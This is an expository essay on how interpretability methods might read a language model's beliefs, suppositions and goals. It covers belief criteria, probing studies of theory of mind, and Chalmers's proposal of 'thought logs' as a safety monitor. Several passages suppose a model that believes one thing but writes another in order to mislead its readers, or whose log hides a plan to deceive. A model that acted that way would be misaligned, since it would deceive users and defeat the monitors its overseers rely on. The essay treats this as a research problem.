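The argument is valid, so "Rome is north of Paris" must have the same content in both premises. But the first premise doesn't assert that Rome is north of Paris, and someone who knows that Rome is south of Paris can accept it and reject the second. So asserting a sentence adds something that isn't part of its content.

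Adding the word "true" to the content doesn't change this. "If it is true that Rome is north of Paris, the map is upside down" doesn't assert that Rome is north of Paris. Likewise, the truth values that probes read from activations may hold only for the sake of argument.

### Four conditions for belief

With people, economists sometimes use payments to find out what someone believes. They ask for a credence x, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition turns out to be true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out to be false. For someone whose real credence is q, the expected payment is

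q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)(1 − x²)

which is highest when x = q. A person with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents from saying so, but only 70 cents from claiming to be certain. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose to look for beliefs inside the model. They set four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

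The first is accuracy. The beliefs we decode should mostly be true on statements where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on false text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but they rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test. Even accuracy is impossible to test on an unsettled claim such as "humans have free will", although researchers might want to know whether a model believes it.

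Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent and to extend to combinations of sentences. Rewordings, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should also get the same score. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not give high probability to both "even" and "odd".

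Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. A model would fail this condition if it put true statements about cities at the positive end of a direction and true statements about animals at the negative end, even though it used a single direction. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. A model could track the truth in a different way for each subject, but researchers then could not read its beliefs about a subject they had not studied.

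The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for staying dry. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, they have some evidence of use. Predicting the effect of such a change is generally harder, because it depends on what the model is trying to do. Having more true beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two would say different things.

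These conditions work well for ruling out probes that detect negation or sentence length, but less well for separating belief from supposition. When a model reads a statement without being asked to suppose anything, what it takes for granted and what it believes are the same. A state that meant "true for present purposes" could therefore pass the tests of accuracy, coherence and uniformity. It could pass the umbrella test too, because a model asked to suppose that umbrellas leak should also recommend something other than an umbrella.

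One way to tell belief from supposition is to see what happens when the supposition ends. A user could ask a model to suppose that Rome is north of Paris, ask it some questions, and then withdraw the supposition. A state that marks belief should stay the same throughout, while one that marks supposition should change when the supposition begins and again when it is withdrawn. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time, though they suggest that some of them should survive new information within a conversation.

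### Applying the conditions to a truth direction

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a state behaves like a belief, which is a separate question from what the state is about. The earlier criteria of information and use address that second question. Chalmers describes information as upstream of a state and use as downstream. A neuron represents edges at a certain angle under the information criterion because such edges make it fire, while a state represents cats under the use criterion if amplifying it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those, but often leaves several possible contents.

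Both accounts apply to the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found by training on affirmative and negated statements together.

| Condition | How the general truth direction does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Well. It separated true from false statements almost perfectly on topics left out of training. |
| Coherence | Partly. It handles "not", but other studies found that rewording a statement can weaken the separation. |
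| Uniformity | Partly. It carries over to new topics, but Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions change with the layer and with the question around the statement. |
| Use | Unknown. Bürger and colleagues did not intervene on it. |
| Information, as a source of content | Present, although other properties may go along with truth in the same statements. |
| Use, as a source of content | Unknown, for the same reason. |

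On this evidence, the direction carries information about whether simple statements are true. This does not show that the model treats a statement's position along the direction as a judgment of whether the statement is true, let alone as its own belief. Interventions on similar directions, by Marks and Tegmark and by Ying and colleagues, have had mixed results.

Goals would need a different kind of test. According to one standard principle, a system desires p roughly when it acts in ways that would bring p about if its beliefs were true. A probe trained on true and false statements therefore can't be expected to find desires, since a model's desires can differ from its beliefs. Chalmers notes that to extend probes to goals, researchers would need independent information about those goals.

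Whether language models have goals of this kind is also unsettled. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models have internal representations of the world on most leading theories of representation. But they think full beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they think a model's output may not be stable enough for a goal to be the best explanation of it. They find models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of goals.

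### Whose belief it is

Models often process text about people who are mistaken, so a state that looks like a model's belief may instead represent someone else's. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tests whether a model represents its own beliefs separately from other people's. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. The statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only when she sees the swap.

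Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story followed by a statement, then trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether the main character believed it. Many heads contained information about whether the statement was true. Most of the belief probes did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

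They then pushed the activations along a direction that stood for "the character believes this, but it is false" and asked the model what the character believed. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Character is right | Character is mistaken | Correct in both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, edited | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
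| DeepSeek-7B, unedited | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, edited | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Random pushes had little effect, so the direction does affect the answers, but the last column is a reason to be cautious about what it does. A push that only made a model more likely to name the milk originally in the pitcher would also help when the character is mistaken and hurt when the character is right. DeepSeek's share of stories answered correctly in both versions hardly changed, because the gains and losses almost cancel out. Mistral's share clearly improved, which is better evidence that it can track what Noor has seen.

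The "self" in the paper's title is an all-knowing reader of the story. Noor and her pitcher are invented, so the model presumably doesn't believe that any real pitcher contains almond milk. The probes separate what is true in a story from what a character thinks, and neither is what the model believes about the world. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) comes closer to testing the self because it makes the model one of the players in a room, and in some scenarios the model lacks information that other players have.

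Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined how a model arrives at its answer. In their stories, Bob might fill one container with beer and Carla might fill another with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most detail and propose that it works as follows:

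1. It numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks in order of appearance, much as Dai and colleagues had found for objects in boxes.
2. At each drink's token, it stores the drink's number together with the numbers of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question arrives, it copies the numbers of the character and container in the question to the last token, and looks back for the drink stored with the same numbers.
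4. This gives it the number of the drink. It then looks back a second time to retrieve the drink itself.

Prakash and colleagues tested the last step with two stories. The original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the right answer was "coffee". The other story reversed the order and used new drinks, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activation at the last token from the other story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". This makes sense if the activation in those layers means something like "the first drink".

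When a story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model seems to add another step. Prakash and colleagues took the activations for a sentence saying that one character could see the other and put them into a story that said the opposite. In certain layers, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. They suspect that the model uses the sentence to look up the observed character's number, but they could not confirm this with stories that had only two characters.

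These experiments explain more than a probe can, because they predict which wrong answer each intervention will produce. But in the main stories, a character either is right about a container's contents or does not know them. Since nobody is mistaken, the model could answer by working out who had access to which fact, without representing a belief that conflicts with the facts. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, the collection that includes the story about Noor.

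A model's representation of other people's beliefs may also be less stable than its representation of the facts. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which belief representations improved with model size and with training to follow instructions. The representation of what is true in a story changed little with the prompt, but the representation of a character's belief changed even with differences in wording that should not have mattered.

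Models show a related weakness when asked about a user's own beliefs. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. If someone writes "I believe that Rome is north of Paris" and asks "Do I believe that Rome is north of Paris?", the correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent when the user's belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

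The models did better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. The results published with *Belief in the Machine* show 80.7 per cent accuracy on third-person tasks and 54.4 per cent on first-person ones. The models may lose track of what the user believes, or they may keep track of it but respond to "I believe" by checking the fact, perhaps because they were trained to correct people's mistakes. Probing for the user's belief on the questions that the models get wrong would help to decide between these explanations.

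### Thought logging

If researchers could recover propositions, the attitudes taken toward them and who holds those attitudes, they could keep the running record that Chalmers calls a thought log. He takes a format for the entries from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from them. An entry in Lewis's format records whether Karl believes or desires a proposition, to what degree and when. It identifies the proposition by a sentence and the context and language in which that sentence expresses it.

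Chalmers gives a short log for a chess program. The program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Here is an invented log for a model after a user asks it to suppose that Rome is north of Paris and say which city would then have the colder winters.

| Time | Attitude | Degree | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
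| 1 | Belief | 0.99 | Paris is north of Rome. |
| 2 | Supposition | – | Rome is north of Paris. |
| 3 | Belief | 0.8 | If Rome were north of Paris, Rome would have the colder winters. |
| 4 | Desire | 0.9 | The user finds out which city would be colder. |

The first two sentences can't both be true, but the model is not inconsistent, because it believes one and only supposes the other. Without the second column, a monitor might report that the model had changed its belief about European geography. The second entry also goes beyond Lewis's format, which includes only belief and desire. He hoped to analyse all other attitudes in terms of those two, while Chalmers would allow more kinds of entry.

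If a system that believes p also believes "p or q" for every q, a complete log would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones. He also describes two extensions. Reason logging would link an entry to the earlier ones that led to it; for example, it would link the chess program's move to its goal of winning. Mechanism logging would show which internal states were responsible.

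Lewis imagined having physical facts that nobody has about a person like Karl, but researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network. They still lack a complete theory for inferring attitudes from these data, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He assessed four existing methods in early 2025, before Anthropic and others developed sentence decoders.

One of them is causal tracing. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answers "Paris". They corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives this answer, then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring it back. They can change the weights at the place they find so that the model answers "Rome" and even advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has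 a tower called".

| Method | Does it yield propositions? | Can it find ones nobody expected? | Which attitudes? | Main weakness, according to Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Yes, one at a time | No | Belief or knowledge | Results depend on the wording and on the direction of the question |
| Probes | Yes, with a separate probe for each | No, though probes for names, countries and their binding help | Belief-like ones | Training requires knowing what is true |
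| Sparse autoencoders | Mostly concepts | Yes, for concepts | None clearly | They leave concepts unbound, and their labels are fragile |
| Chain of thought | Yes, already in sentences | Yes | Potentially several | It can be unfaithful and incomplete, and many systems don't reason in writing |

Each of the first two methods covers what the other misses. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use, because it identifies a state by its effect on the output, whereas probes rely on information unless researchers add an intervention. None of the four methods reliably covers both goals and beliefs, which seriously limits their value for safety, where the worry is often about a system's goals.

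### Objections to reading networks this way

Propositional attitudes may be the wrong way to describe a neural network. Paul and Patricia Churchland have long argued that belief and desire belong to a crude folk theory that science should replace, and a network trained on text may fit that theory even less well than a brain does. Chalmers replies that researchers can refine the categories. His generalized attitudes include any state that works roughly like a model of the world or a goal, and he thinks explanations will always need attitudes like these. A system can have them without being built around sentence-like internal states.

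This defends representation in general well, but propositions less well. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama seems to mark a jar as gone without recording which box it is gone from. One could log this as a generalized attitude, but neither "the jar is gone" nor "the jar is not in Box 2" would predict the model's mistakes as well as a description of the mark itself. And if the definition of a generalized attitude is loose enough to include thermostats, a network can meet it even if attitudes aren't the most useful way to describe that network.

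Some content may also be more like a map than a sentence. Suppose a model stores a latitude of 48.9 degrees for Paris and 41.9 for Rome. It could compute from these that Paris is north of Rome, but it may have no state that represents that proposition until someone asks. Chalmers allows for this by letting the objects of attitudes be spatial structures or sets of possible worlds. A mouse with a map-like representation of its surroundings then counts as endorsing the map, which can be accurate or inaccurate.

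The same difficulty arises when someone has to write the log. A map of a thousand places shows which place is further north for each of 499,500 pairs, and no short list of sentences conveys all of that. Chalmers accepts that logs may need new notation. But a monitor also has to know which of these relations the model is using at a given moment, and the map is the same regardless of which one it is using.

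A third objection is that there may be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies the argument from Quine and Davidson to thought logging and concludes that if incompatible sets of attitudes fit equally well, a log's contents will depend on choices its designers made beforehand. For example, a model that writes "Rome is north of Paris" might believe it and want to inform the reader, or disbelieve it and want to mislead. According to the abstract, we must either give up the view that a system's attitudes are whichever ones make the best sense of it, or find strict constraints that pick out one set.

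As in Lewis's version of the problem, access to the network's internal states provides more constraints than behaviour alone. The second interpretation becomes more plausible if the state that a model uses to answer geography questions honestly still represents Paris as further north when the model writes the false sentence. But generalizing the attitudes relaxes the conditions for having one, so if anything it lets more sets of attitudes fit. Some of this indeterminacy would be harmless, such as whether to call a state a weak belief or a strong suspicion. It would matter a great deal, though, if one acceptable log included a plan to deceive and another did not.

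Finally, what a state represents may depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where a different substance looks and behaves like water. A person there could be internally just like someone on Earth, but their word "water" would refer to the other substance. Similarly, suppose two models had exactly the same internal states, but "Rome" and "Paris" referred to the European cities for one model and to the cities in Georgia and Texas for the other. "Rome is north of Paris" would be false for the first model and true for the second, because Rome, Georgia, lies slightly north of Paris, Texas.

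Chalmers responds that interpreters can include facts about the environment in their data, as far as they know them. They can also restrict themselves to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, or describe things in neutral terms, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Neutral terms are awkward for a language model, which has no obvious "around here". An entry such as "the city called Rome is north of the city called Paris" might be enough to predict what the model will write next, but whether the model is mistaken depends on which cities they are.
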